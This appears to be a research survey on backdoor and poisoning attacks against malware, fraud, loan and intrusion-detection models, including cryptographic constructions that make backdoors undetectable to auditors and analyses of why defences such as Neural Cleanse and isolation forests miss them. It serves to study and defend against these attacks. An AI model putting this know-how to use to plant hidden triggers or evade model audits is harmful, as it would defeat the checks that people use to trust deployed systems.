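Relabelling does little against clean-label poisoning because the labels are already correct. It helps only if the attacker's changes make antivirus engines flag a harmless file as malicious. *RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked this for an attack on detectors that read a file's raw bytes. The attack altered harmless programs until the current model classified them as suspicious, then added the trigger. When the vendor updates the model with these files, relying on the trigger is the easiest way to fit their harmless labels. With 320 poisoned files, 1% of the update data, the share of triggered malware that passed one detector rose from 5% to between 65%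 and 73%.

The researchers uploaded 200 of the poisoned files to VirusTotal, where only two drew flags from five or more engines. The detector itself, however, gave the files an average maliciousness score of about 0.85 out of 1. A vendor that investigates files whose labels contradict its model might therefore notice them, but an analyst would find that each one was harmless. A second detector resisted the basic attack much better, letting through only about 14% of triggered malware, but it let through over 99% when the researchers used a more elaborate trigger.

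Attackers can also manipulate the engines' verdicts. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Under Siege*, hid small, well-known malicious files inside harmless Android apps, where the files did nothing. VirusTotal's engines flagged all 160 apps the researchers uploaded. Training a detector on such apps causes false alarms but does not create a backdoor for malware. In a simulation, five mislabelled variants of the TikTok app were enough to make detectors flag the real app in most or all runs, at a setting that allowed 1% false alarms. Agreement between engines can therefore mislead a vendor that relies on it, because many of them may be flagging the same planted file.

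Removing exact duplicates would not help much either, since the poisoned files are different programs that share only a few measurements. Severi and colleagues instead tried looking for groups of similar files to defend against combined selection, but their clustering method removed only 1,607 of the 6,000 poisoned files and discarded more than a third of the clean harmless ones.

### Filtering out unusual files

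They had more success with an isolation forest, which looks for items that are easy to separate from the rest. The table gives the results for the LightGBM model and the 17-feature trigger.

| How the attacker chose the trigger's values | Triggered malware caught before filtering | Caught after filtering | Poisoned files removed, of 6,000 | Clean harmless files removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately, favouring rare values | 59% | 99% | 6,000 | 11,184 |
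| Separately, favouring weak evidence | 56% | 99% | 6,000 | 11,480 |
| In combination | 83% | 84% | 204 | 8,927 |

The filter worked only on data reduced to the 32 most important features. On the full data, it found about 1% of the poisoned files. The results were still fairly encouraging for vendors, because the filter stopped the stronger attacks, and the one attack that survived got only 17% of triggered malware past the detector.

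More recent results are less encouraging. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, repeated the attack on two later versions of EMBER, again poisoning 1% of the data. When they poisoned harmless files that resembled malware, combined selection succeeded 87% of the time on the 2018 data, and the isolation forest found none of the poisoned files. On the 2024 data, a related method succeeded 99% of the time, and the isolation forest found only 10% of the poisoned files. But when they picked the harmless files at random, no method succeeded more than 18% of the time on the 2024 data. They changed only the measurements, without building working files, so a real attack might succeed less often.

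*Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate filter. It groups the training examples labelled harmless by their most important features and treats the largest group as clean. It trains a model on that group and the known malicious examples, adds the groups that the model predicts best, and repeats until it has accepted 80% of the groups. In tests on network traffic, discarding the remaining groups cut the success rate of the more conspicuous attack to between 0% and 6%, but it also removed good data and could make the model less accurate. Overwriting the key features of those groups instead generally preserved more accuracy but let the attack succeed up to 11% of the time. More poisoned examples got past the filter when the attacker imitated normal traffic, though that attack was weaker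 to begin with.

This filter does not need a trusted set of clean examples, which would be expensive to have experts check. A vendor also has to keep its false alarm rate very low, since each false alarm interferes with a customer's work, and this rules out some defences with mathematical guarantees.

### How many files an attacker would need

For a vendor that trains on 100 million files, a poisoning rate of 1% means a million poisoned files, and even the 0.1% in *Jigsaw Puzzle* would mean 100,000. An attacker would find it much harder to upload that many unnoticed than to add 6,000 rows to EMBER. The attacker could need far fewer if, as Xin and colleagues assume, the vendor updates its model with only a small batch of recent files.

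Much lower rates have worked on network intrusion detectors. *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) reports successful backdoors with as little as 0.001% of the training data poisoned, which would be 1,000 examples in 100 million if the rate held at that scale. However, software processes the raw packets before the model sees them, so the attacker has to alter the packets in a way that still produces the trigger afterwards (*PCAP-Backdoor*, 2025). *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) assumes an attacker who can also change labels, for example by uploading a poisoned dataset to a public site or bribing the people who label the data.

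None of the malware studies tested whether poisoned files sent through a commercial vendor's collection process would reach the finished product. Such a test could weaken software that people rely on. Lan and colleagues deliberately uploaded only a few files to VirusTotal, marked them as research and then had them deleted.

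## Backdoor experiments on fraud, loan and intrusion data

Researchers have also planted backdoors in models trained on insurance claims, loans, card payments and network traffic. Many of these attacks needed very few poisoned rows. But the attack on the vehicle-insurance model, the closest case to ordinary fraud detection, mostly failed. None of the experiments reproduced a complete fraud-detection system.

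### How tables differ from images

The best-known early backdoor experiments used images, where every pixel is a number on the same scale and an attacker can change any pixel. Tables are less uniform. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) lists four differences between tables and images that affect how an attacker can build a trigger.

Each column in a table has its own range, so a value that is ordinary in one column would be absurd in another. Categories come from a fixed list. Software often turns a category such as merchant type into yes-or-no columns, exactly one of which must be "yes", so a trigger that set two of them to "yes" would create an impossible row. The order of the columns has no meaning, so a table has no equivalent of a small mark in the corner of a picture. One field can also change the result by itself, which a single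 pixel rarely does.

Algorithms designed for images don't account for these limits. When Cartella and colleagues applied one to loan applications, 87% of the values it produced were unrealistic. They then modified it to correct each value to a valid one and prevented it from changing four of the 20 fields, including age and credit history. Their evasion attack still succeeded every time. This suggests that the limits on a table restrict an attacker's choices but don't necessarily prevent an attack.

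### Two insurance tasks with opposite results

In *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024) tested backdoors on two insurance tasks. Four of the six researchers worked at the German insurer Debeka, though they used public datasets. For each task, they trained a neural network and a gradient-boosted tree model built with LightGBM.

The first task was to predict how much a health-insurance customer would claim, which an insurer could use to set premiums. A dishonest broker might want these predictions to be too low, because cheaper contracts sell better and earn the broker bonuses. The researchers made up customers who looked expensive to insure, such as a smoker with diabetes and heart disease, and gave them a claim of 12,645, which is fairly low in data where claims ran from 1,122 to 63,770. One trigger was a combination of disease, city and job title.

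Adding a single poisoned row to 11,123 real ones halved the prediction for a customer identical to the one in that row. To check whether the models had merely memorised the row, the researchers also tested 20 customers who shared the trigger but differed in most other fields. Adding a few poisoned rows lowered the predictions for these customers too. All three triggers worked on both models, and errors on ordinary customers did not noticeably change.

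The second task was to detect fraud in 15,420 vehicle-insurance claims, 923 of which were fraudulent. Before the attack, each model caught 88 of the 92 frauds in the test set, a recall of 95.7%, but also flagged about 640 of the 1,450 honest claims. The researchers then added up to 1,000 poisoned claims (8% of the training set), labelled as honest.

In most cases, the researchers needed at least 200 copies of a poisoned claim to bring its score below the threshold of 0.5. The most successful trigger included the car make Mercedes, which appeared only three times in the training data. With this trigger, 40 copies were enough to get the poisoned claim past the neural network. To affect other claims with the trigger, they needed more than 200 copies for the network and even more for the trees. Another trigger never worked reliably on other claims.

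An insurer that removed duplicates would have deleted nearly all of these copies. When the researchers varied the poisoned claims to avoid this, the attack became even weaker. It failed against the trees with every trigger and affected the network only with the Mercedes trigger. Even with 1,000 poisoned claims, that trigger was unreliable.

### Why the fraud model was harder to backdoor

The two tasks differed in several ways that could explain the gap.

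| | Health claims | Vehicle fraud |
|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts | An amount | Fraud or no fraud |
| Training rows before poisoning | 11,123 | 12,335 |
| Input fields | 12 | 32 |
| Adjustable numbers in the neural network | 52,291 | 701 |
| Fewest training rows allowed at the end of a tree branch | 27 | 170 |
| Extra weight on each fraud | Not applicable | About 60 times in the trees, 16 times in the network |
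| Poisoned rows needed | One halved the prediction for an identical customer | Usually 200 or more copies |

Kühlem and colleagues thought the data was probably one of the main reasons. The health data has fewer fields, and some of its influential categories have rare values, which make good triggers. The researchers also suspected that the complexity of the models contributed, along with their own decision to favour recall, which made the fraud models more likely to classify a claim as fraudulent.

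Categorical fields do not in themselves explain the gap, because seven of the 12 health inputs are categories and the attack worked well there. In the vehicle data, a rare category produced the best trigger. The neural network may have been especially sensitive to this trigger because the researchers had replaced each car make with its fraud rate in the training data. If they recalculated the rates after poisoning, adding 40 claims labeled honest to the three real Mercedes claims would have brought the rate for Mercedes close to zero.

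Class imbalance is not a convincing explanation either. Only 6% of the vehicle claims were fraudulent, and a model trained on such data tends to classify every claim as honest, which is what the attacker wants. Experiments on images partly support this. *RPP* (2026) reports that backdoors moving images from rare classes into the most common one worked better as the imbalance grew. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (2024) points to an opposite effect, because an attacker who poisons images at random gets few from the rare classes and has more trouble changing their labels.

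The researchers' correction for imbalance is a more likely cause. They added artificial frauds to the training set and then, in the tree model, gave each fraud about 60 times the weight of an honest claim. At that weight, 200 poisoned claims labelled as honest count for about as much as three frauds (200 / 60.5 ≈ 3.3). In the network, where the weight was 16, they count for about as much as 12 frauds.

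The evidence is mixed on whether simpler models resist backdoors better. Making the health network much smaller did not protect it, while smaller tree models were somewhat more robust. For vehicle fraud, raising the limit on end points per tree from 52 to 150 changed little. But a model with more trees, up to 500 end points in each, and a minimum of 20 rows per end point instead of 170 was much easier to backdoor.

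That minimum may matter a great deal. With a minimum of 170, a few dozen poisoned claims must share an end point with many unpoisoned claims, including heavily weighted frauds, and the score reflects the whole group. With a minimum of 20, the tree can give the poisoned claims their own end point. However, the researchers changed several settings at once and did not repeat the attack without the extra weight on frauds, so neither explanation is proven.

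An insurer relying on these settings for protection would also have to accept many false alarms, since the fraud models flagged about 44% of honest claims. The two tasks also had different criteria for success, because any drop in a predicted health claim helps the attacker, whereas a fraud score has to cross the threshold.

### Short triggers in loan data

The earlier study by Pleiter and colleagues had more worrying results. It covered three neural networks designed for tables and several public datasets, including one of about 589,000 loans. The researchers assumed that the attacker could read and alter the training data but did not know which model the victim would use.

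The first triggers set one to three fields to values 10% beyond the normal range. One field was usually enough for an attack success rate near 100%, even at low poisoning rates, and larger triggers needed slightly fewer poisoned rows. A simple range check would stop this attack, so the second set of triggers gave the three most important fields their most common values. The researchers confirmed that no clean row contained all three values together. These triggers needed more poisoned data, up to 3% of the training set, but usually worked almost as well.

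The method also worked on XGBoost, where most versions reached 100% at very low poisoning rates. It worked on the loan data when every poisoned row kept its correct label, but this required about twice the poisoning rate. The loan models without a backdoor were right only about two-thirds of the time, so an attacker can backdoor a model that isn't especially accurate.

Some of these success rates may overstate the backdoor's effect. Changing the three most important fields may change the output of even a clean model, one without a backdoor. On a physics dataset, the in-range trigger made the clean model give the attacker's chosen answer in most cases. A fair test therefore has to apply the trigger to a clean model as well and count only the difference between the two success rates.

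Influential fields also make backdoors harder to find. Pleiter and colleagues tried possible trigger values one field at a time and found that, in a loan model with no backdoor, changing the credit sub-grade alone could push more than 90% of predictions into one class. An auditor looking for any small change with a large effect would probably find this legitimate dependence before finding a three-field trigger.

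### CatBack and categorical triggers

Most earlier attacks on tables had used only numerical fields. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, developed a way to include categories. Their algorithm improves a trigger through many small adjustments, which is easy with an amount but makes no sense for a merchant type. They therefore converted each category into a number that reflects how rare it is:

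r = (c_max − c) / (c_max − 1).

Here c is the number of times the category occurs, and c_max is the count for the most common category in that column. If four categories occur 50, 50, 30 and 20 times, the formula gives 0, 0, 0.41 and 0.61. The method then raises one of the two tied zeros to 0.01 so that every category has its own number.

The algorithm can then search for one set of adjustments that pushes many rows towards the attacker's chosen result. It also penalises rows that move far from the most common values. Afterwards, it rounds each category's number to the nearest valid one and converts it back to the category's name. The poisoned table therefore contains only real categories and in-range numbers. The same adjustments can produce different values in different rows.

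With 1% of the data poisoned, CatBack succeeded more than 90% of the time in most tests. A trigger designed on a neural network also worked on XGBoost, with success rates of 94% to 99% on data about household income and bank marketing. When the attacker had only a tenth of the data to study, success fell to as low as 52% on these two smaller datasets but still exceeded 99% on the three large ones.

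CatBack did not always outperform simpler attacks. When Tajalli and colleagues tested a trigger made of random valid values, it succeeded more than 99% of the time against XGBoost on both smaller datasets, slightly more often than CatBack, so an attacker may not need an elaborate method to backdoor a tree model. They also retested the in-range trigger from 2023, which worked only 19% of the time against XGBoost on the income data, so the earlier near-perfect results did not carry over to every dataset.

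The researchers also uploaded poisoned data to Vertex AI, a Google cloud service that can prepare a table and train a model automatically. With 2% of the rows poisoned, the attack succeeded between 97% and 100% of the time on five datasets. Ordinary accuracy fell by at most 0.4 percentage points, and the service gave no warning. A vendor that trains its models this way cannot assume that the platform will detect poisoned data.

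One of the five datasets contained card payments, 0.2% of them fraudulent. The 100% success rate on this dataset was for making the model answer "fraud", which is the opposite of what a thief wants. In separate tests outside Vertex AI, the researchers made "genuine" the target answer and reported success rates of about 99.9%. But 99.8% of the payments were genuine, so if the researchers measured success on all test payments, a model that ignored the trigger would have scored almost the same. These figures therefore do not establish that CatBack can get a fraudulent card payment approved.

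### How the defences performed

Tajalli and colleagues tested four backdoor defences and two general methods for finding unusual rows. Most of the results are for a 2% poisoning rate and triggers designed with the whole dataset.

| Method | What it does | Result against CatBack |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | Looks for poisoned rows through a network's internal values | Failed in more than 75% of cases, although the researchers supplied the poisoning rate |
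| Neural Cleanse | Searches a finished model for a trigger | Flagged no backdoored model |
| Beatrix | Looks for unusual patterns in a network's internal values | Flagged no backdoored model |
| Fine-Pruning | Removes parts of a network and retrains the rest | Cut the success rate to 25% or less in three of ten tests, but left it between 64% and 100% in the others |
| Isolation forest | Looks for rows that are easy to separate from the rest | Found none of 520 poisoned rows in the income data |
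| DBSCAN | Looks for rows that lie outside dense groups | Found 94 of the 520, but also flagged 14,204 clean rows |

The failures of Neural Cleanse and Beatrix are less informative than they look, because four of the five datasets have only two classes. Neural Cleanse estimates how large a trigger each class would need and checks whether one class stands out:

score = |x − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

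Here x is the trigger size for one class, and MAD is the median distance of all the trigger sizes from their median. A score above 2 suggests a backdoor. With two classes, both sizes are equally far from the median, so the distances cancel and the score is always 1 / 1.4826, or about 0.67. All but one of the scores published for two-class data are close to this figure, for clean and backdoored models alike. Beatrix has the same problem. Its published scores are logarithms, and nearly all of those for two-class data are −0.39, the logarithm of 1 / 1.4826.

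Neither test, used in this way, could have flagged a fraud model, even one with a backdoor. A vendor's report that a two-class model "passed Neural Cleanse" would therefore be very weak evidence that the model is clean. Pleiter and colleagues had already noted that the method fails with two classes. The fifth dataset has seven classes of forest, so the missed detections there are better evidence that CatBack can evade these defences.

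Isolation forest probably failed for a different reason. CatBack keeps poisoned rows close to the most common values, so they may look more typical than many clean rows. In the malware tests, isolation forest also mostly missed triggers whose values normally occur together.

The researchers simulated concept drift by changing a quarter of the columns, then retrained the models on partly changed data. After retraining, the attack success rate fell to between 19% and 24% for one type of network but stayed above 91% for another. The published scores and pruning results cover only neural networks, so they don't show how a buyer should check XGBoost, which the same attack backdoored easily.

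### Models that read an example table

Tabular foundation models, a newer kind of model, create another place to hide a backdoor. They come trained on many other tables. The user supplies labelled examples along with the new rows, and the model uses the examples to predict the labels of the new rows without changing its parameters. A bank could supply 2,000 past payments marked as fraudulent or genuine, and replace them whenever fraud patterns changed.

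Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, on network traffic records. They used 2,000 example rows, half of them malicious, and 1,000 test rows, and ran each test five times. They planted the backdoor by adding a trigger to some of the example rows and labelling those rows benign.

With only ten poisoned rows (0.5% of the table), TabPFN-2.5 classified 95.9% of malicious connections with the trigger as benign on one dataset, and TabICL classified 99.7% as benign. On the other dataset, the figures were 100% and 99.7%. Even with 400 poisoned rows, both models correctly classified more than 99.8% of ordinary connections in the first dataset.

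The fixed version of the trigger set the chosen fields to ten standard deviations above their average, which a basic check for extreme values should catch. The researchers did not check whether real traffic could produce such a record. The task was also easy, since all the models were almost perfect before the attack. The results show how strongly a few rows can influence these models, but not that an outsider could get past a working intrusion detector.

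The attack success rate against XGBoost was zero in the same test, which could give buyers false confidence. Nassiri and colleagues trained that model only on the clean version of the 2,000 rows, as a control, so it had not learned to associate the trigger with the benign label. In the experiments by Pleiter, Tajalli and their colleagues, XGBoost models trained on poisoned rows readily learned the backdoor.

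An attacker may also want to change only one decision, such as the result of a particular loan application. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) studies this narrower attack on the newer models TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3.5. The attacker again alters the table the model reads when making the prediction, not the model itself.

An auditor who examined only the model file would therefore miss the backdoor, because the same file can produce normal or manipulated scores depending on the example table it uses. If the bank maintains that table, the vendor's assurances about the model do not cover it. To investigate a suspicious score later, the bank would need the exact version of the table that the model used and a record of where its rows and labels came from.

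Nassiri and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker, who could choose which real rows went into the table but could not alter them or their labels. This attacker filled up to 20% of the table with rows that resembled the opposite class, and accuracy did not systematically fall. The researchers tested only one way of choosing rows, but the contrast with the stronger attacker suggests that controlling who can edit and label examples would remove much of the danger.

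Once a bank finds the poisoned examples, it can delete them so that the model no longer reads them. Repairing a trained model usually takes more work. In *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree*, Lin, Chung and colleagues (2025) developed a way to add or remove training rows in finished gradient-boosted trees without retraining everything. On a dataset of handwritten digits, they planted a backdoor through an update, and the attack succeeded 100% of the time. Removing the poisoned rows cut the success rate to 9.7%, close to the 8.9% for a model that had never been poisoned. However, they already knew which rows to remove, which a bank usually would not know.

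### What the experiments leave out

All these studies changed the rows that went into a model. A thief has to act earlier, by making a payment or filing a claim, and the institution's software then calculates many of the features. Suppose the trigger includes a £64 payment, and the model uses the amount as a multiple of the customer's average payment. The model receives 0.8 for a customer who usually spends £80 and 6.4 for one who usually spends £10. To produce the same value every time, the thief would have to know each victim's payment history.

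This problem is easy to miss in the public card data because its publishers replaced 28 of the 30 fields with mathematical combinations of the original ones to protect customers. A researcher can write any number into these fields, but a thief can't set them directly.

Most of the experiments also let the attacker choose the labels. At a bank, an outsider could only use clean-label poisoning, which would probably mean making many genuine payments that contain the trigger. The clean-label results on loans suggest this is possible, but it costs money and leaves a record of accounts that behave alike.

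The studies also leave out velocity rules, which limit how often or how much a card, account or device can pay within a set time. Such a rule might block the sixth payment from one device in an hour whatever score the model gave it, so a backdoor in the model would not disable the rule. To stay under the limit, the thief would have to spread the frauds over more cards and devices, and might then lose control of some fields in the trigger.

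Human review offers little protection against a strong backdoor because triggered frauds would score below the threshold, where investigators seldom look. Reviewers could still catch some of these frauds if the bank also sent them a random sample of approved payments, or if a separate rule flagged the transaction.

Choosing the fields for the trigger may be the attacker's biggest obstacle. A health-insurance applicant can understate their weight a little, but cannot change their age without making a false statement that could invalidate the contract. A trigger based on a disease, a city and a job helps only people who fit that description, and Kühlem and colleagues thought an attacker would probably need several backdoors to make much money. For the vehicle data, they designed one trigger around the fields that a fraudster could influence most easily, but it worked less well than the one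 with the rare Mercedes.

An insider who can change labels and features has fewer of these problems. Kühlem and colleagues thought that outsiders posed a relatively low risk to internal models like theirs, but that people with access to the model and its training data could carry out such attacks comparatively easily.

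## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

Cryptographers have proved that, for certain backdoors, no practical test can tell a backdoored model from a clean one unless the same test could also break widely trusted cryptography. This is a stronger result than the experiments on poisoned tables, where most of the defences researchers tried missed the backdoor but a better one might have found it. The proofs apply to particular kinds of model and inspection, so their importance for a bank depends on which kind of model it buys and how much of that model it can examine.

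### A loan classifier from a dishonest provider

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, describe a bank that pays an outside company, which they call Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The model decides whether to approve a loan based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests the model on applications that Snoogle has never seen and finds it as accurate as Snoogle promised.

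But Snoogle has kept a secret key that lets it turn any application the model would refuse into a slightly different one that the model will approve. The change might affect only the last few digits of the loan amount. Snoogle can then sell a "profile-cleaning" service, telling each customer what to write on the form. A dishonest vendor of a fraud model could sell the same service to card thieves.

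### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two ways of producing a model. An honest trainer runs the agreed training method. A dishonest trainer runs a different method, which produces a model and a secret key. An auditor then receives a model from one of them and has to decide which trainer made it. The auditor's advantage is

| P(answers "backdoored" when the model is backdoored) − P(answers "backdoored" when it is clean) |.

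An auditor who guesses at random or calls every model backdoored has an advantage of zero. A backdoor is undetectable if every practical auditing method has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks extremely fast as the secret key gets longer. "Practical" excludes methods whose running time becomes unmanageable as the key gets longer, such as trying every possible key.

Undetectability has two main versions, which differ in what the auditor can see. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if auditors cannot detect it by submitting inputs and looking at the outputs. It is white-box undetectable if auditors cannot detect it even with the model's full description, including every weight. A bank that sends payments to a vendor's server and gets back scores can run only black-box tests. A bank that receives the model file can run all of those tests and many others.

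### From a checksum to a digital signature

Goldwasser and colleagues build their first backdoor in two steps, starting with a simpler version that uses a checksum. A checksum is a calculation on the digits of an input that has to give a preset result. The last digit of a payment card number is chosen so that the full number passes such a calculation, which lets a website reject most mistyped numbers.

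Suppose a loan application contains 40 amounts, each recorded to the penny. Snoogle divides them into 20 pairs and secretly chooses "odd" or "even" for each pair. An application passes the checksum if the last digits of every pair add up to an odd or even number, as chosen. The chance that an ordinary application passes is

(1/2)^20 ≈ 1 in 1,000,000.

Snoogle can make any application pass by changing at most 20 of the amounts by a penny. It builds the check into the model alongside the honest classifier. The model returns the honest classifier's decision unless the application passes the check, in which case one further digit determines the decision. The paper's formal version uses whether each input number is positive or negative in place of its last digit. It gives 2,048 groups as an example, which would make an accidental match practically impossible.

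This backdoor is easy to copy. Anyone who reads the model or collects enough doctored applications can find Snoogle's choices, because each pair of digits always gives the same result. Snoogle's customers could then doctor other people's applications themselves, and a bank that learned the rule could search its records for everyone who had used the backdoor.

Snoogle can avoid this with a digital signature scheme, which has two linked keys. The holder of the secret signing key can sign any message, and anyone with the public verification key can check the signature. Without the signing key, nobody can produce a valid signature for a new message in a practical amount of time.

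Snoogle puts only the verification key in the model. It treats each application as three parts, which are the ordinary content w, a digit y for the decision it wants, and a set of low-order digits s with room for a signature. If h is the honest classifier, the backdoored classifier h′ works as follows:

h′(w, y, s) = y, if s is a valid signature of w and y;
h′(w, y, s) = h(w, y, s), otherwise.

Anyone without the signing key would have to forge a signature to find a single input on which h and h′ differ. Having the whole model does not help, because the verification key can only check signatures. Nor does a larger test set. The bank that needed 30 million frauds to find a rare trigger by chance could test 30 billion and still not find this one. A program that searches for the trigger would also fail, because it too would have to forge a signature.

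Each signature fits only one application, so a customer who has bought a doctored application cannot use it to work out another. Doctored applications also share no fixed combination of values that an investigator could notice, unlike those in the experiments on insurance and loan data.

However, the signature needs space, and many signatures in common use are 512 bits long. The last two digits of an amount can take 100 values, which is a little under seven bits, so a 512-bit signature would take up the last two digits of nearly 80 amounts. A thief making a card payment controls far fewer fields than that. A program file or an insurance claim with photographs has plenty of room, provided the scoring software reads the relevant digits without rounding them.

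### Tampering only with the random numbers

The signature check is a component that a model without a backdoor would not contain. Goldwasser and colleagues also found a way to plant a backdoor with no added components in networks trained by a method called Random Fourier Features.

Such a network first computes many weighted sums of the input fields, using weights that the trainer draws at random and never adjusts. It then takes the cosine of each sum, which gives a wave between −1 and 1, and learns from the training data how much each wave should count. For an input x, the decision depends on whether this total is positive or negative:

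w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂ cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …

Here each g is a list of random weights, each b is a random shift, and each w is a number learned from the data.

A dishonest trainer first chooses a secret list of changes, k, and then draws the random weights g for each wave so that g·k is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input then shifts every wave by some number of full cycles plus half a cycle, which flips its sign because cos(θ + π) = −cos θ. For example, if two waves have values 0.8 and −0.3 and are multiplied by 1 and 2, their total is 0.2. Adding k changes the total to −0.2, which reverses the decision.

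The trainer does everything else honestly, using the agreed data and program. The random weights look like ordinary random numbers, except that they bunch into evenly spaced bands along one hidden direction. An auditor would have to notice these bands to detect the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any practical test for the bands would also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers and base new encryption methods on them. The paper also describes a similar backdoor, which relies on a different hard problem, for a second type of network with one layer of random weights.

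This backdoor is much easier to copy than the signature version because the same key k works on every input. Anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract the original from the changed version to get k.

The original paper contained no working program. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, wrote one using only numpy and scipy, two free packages for numerical work. This suggests that planting the backdoor takes no special cryptographic software. They also compared the weights and outputs of backdoored and clean models and found no detectable difference. That result adds little to the case for undetectability, because a model can pass a handful of statistical tests and fail the next one. They did not reproduce the lattice argument, and by default their program used an approximation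 of the distribution in the proof.

### A result that holds against unlimited computing power

The 2022 proofs assume that the auditor has limited computing power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) removed that assumption for a class of networks with many layers.

The backdoor relies on a puzzle about plus and minus signs. The solver gets a list of random numbers and must put a plus or a minus in front of each so that the total comes as close to zero as possible. For 0.6, 1.1 and 0.5, one answer is 0.6 − 1.1 + 0.5 = 0. The puzzle becomes very hard when the same signs must bring dozens of lists, each with hundreds of numbers, close to zero. But it is easy to make a puzzle with a known answer by choosing the signs first and then drawing random numbers to suit them.

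In the network, the lists are the weights of the first layer. The signs form a secret list z, with +1 or −1 for every input field. If A is the table of first-layer weights, the trainer has arranged for Az to be almost zero, and so

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax.

The later layers therefore receive almost the same numbers for x + z as for x, and the two outputs are almost identical, even though the inputs differ in every field.

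An honest trainer's table of random weights also has many sign patterns that nearly cancel out, although nobody knows what they are. An auditor with unlimited computing power could find nearly equal numbers of these patterns in clean and backdoored models. Only the dishonest trainer knows one of the patterns, and that knowledge leaves almost no trace in the file.

Bogdanov and colleagues measure the remaining trace by the total variation distance, ε, which is the largest advantage any auditor could have. Given one model that is equally likely to be clean or backdoored, the best auditor is right with probability 1/2 + ε/2. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, ε is about √(m/n), where n is the number of input fields and m the number of sums in the first layer. With 10,000 fields and 100 sums, ε is about 0.1, so the auditor would be right about 55% of the time. A quick test that adds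 up the squares of the weights comes close to this limit, because the total is slightly smaller in a backdoored model.

The proof depends on three conditions. The first layer must consist of random numbers that training leaves unchanged, and it must reduce many input fields to far fewer sums. The remaining layers must not greatly magnify small differences in their input or shrink large ones to almost nothing. The network's inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, which payment data can easily satisfy, for example with amounts in pence.

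To produce a false negative, the attacker starts with an item that the model scores as safe and adds z, or a multiple of it. The altered item gets nearly the same score. If the change has turned an innocent item into one that a sound model would flag, the model misses it. This attacker has less power than Snoogle, which could get any refused application approved. The attacker can make only one fixed pattern of changes and has to find a way to profit from it. In a table with many yes-or-no fields, adding 1 to or subtracting 1 from each field would often produce an impossible row.

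A fraud model also has trouble with the second constraint, because it ends in a single score and its later layers normally discard most of the differences between payments. The trainer could still plant z without leaving more of a trace, but the proof would no longer show that outsiders cannot find pairs of their own. For this reason, Bogdanov and colleagues didn't use an ordinary classifier in their demonstration. They used a network that turns pictures of clothing into lists of numbers, with similar items close together. Measured by the distance between these lists, a picture of an ankle boot was much closer to its backdoored version than to a picture of another ankle boot.

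The demonstration is weaker than the theorem. Its first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 sums, and √(256/784) is about 0.57, so the formula guarantees little secrecy at that size. The researchers left calculating the exact distance for future work. In separate tests on a single layer, the secret pattern brought the output to within about 10⁻¹⁰ of zero, while the best result from three other methods was 0.03. However, they made the cancellation so exact that the proof against unlimited computing power no longer applied. They think it plausible that practical tests would still fail to detect the backdoor.

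They also criticise the earlier work, using a measure of a backdoor's strength that compares what its owner can do with what a capable outsider can do without the key. A strength above one means the key gives its owner an advantage. They put the strength of the 2022 construction with random cosine features below one, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. An outsider could do at least as well by ordinary evasion, so an attacker would gain nothing by planting the backdoor, although the proof that nobody can detect it still stands. By contrast, nobody can use the signature version without the key, though outsiders may find other weaknesses in the same model.

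### How far the proofs reach

These results show that a dishonest trainer could plant a backdoor and that certain inspections would give the same result whether or not the trainer had done so. They are not evidence that any product on the market has one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that detection is impossible only for specially designed backdoors, and detectors do find many cruder ones. Their statement that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions is therefore broader than their theorems.

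The attacker in the proofs must also control the training, or at least its random numbers. Outsiders who poison a vendor's data, as in the malware experiments, lack that control. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning would probably leave traces that statistical tests can find.

The white-box results cover a small part of what banks use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 2022 versions apply only to networks with a single layer of weights from a known random distribution. The proof relies on knowing what clean weights should look like, and no such standard exists for a finished commercial network. The same 2026 paper and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extend the idea to image classifiers that someone else has already trained. Bogdanov and colleagues describe these attacks as more practical than their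 own but with weaker forms of undetectability.

Another approach scrambles the whole model with a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation, which hides how a program works. It could cover far more networks but remains too slow to use. None of these white-box proofs covers gradient-boosted trees.

The signature construction works with any type of model, but it mainly hides the backdoor from people who can only submit inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues accept that someone who has the model itself may be able to tell that it contains a backdoor, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* calls the checking machinery easy to discover. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a version for image classification in which a signature checker runs alongside the main network. It worked as intended but needed a lot of extra computation.

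This is fairly reassuring for a bank that receives the model as a file of trees. A signature check would be hard to hide in a few hundred ordinary trees, and a reviewer could ask what any additional code was for. A bank that uses a scoring service on the vendor's servers lacks this protection. The vendor could run the check in its own software, outside the model, and the bank could not detect it from the scores for any inputs it submitted.

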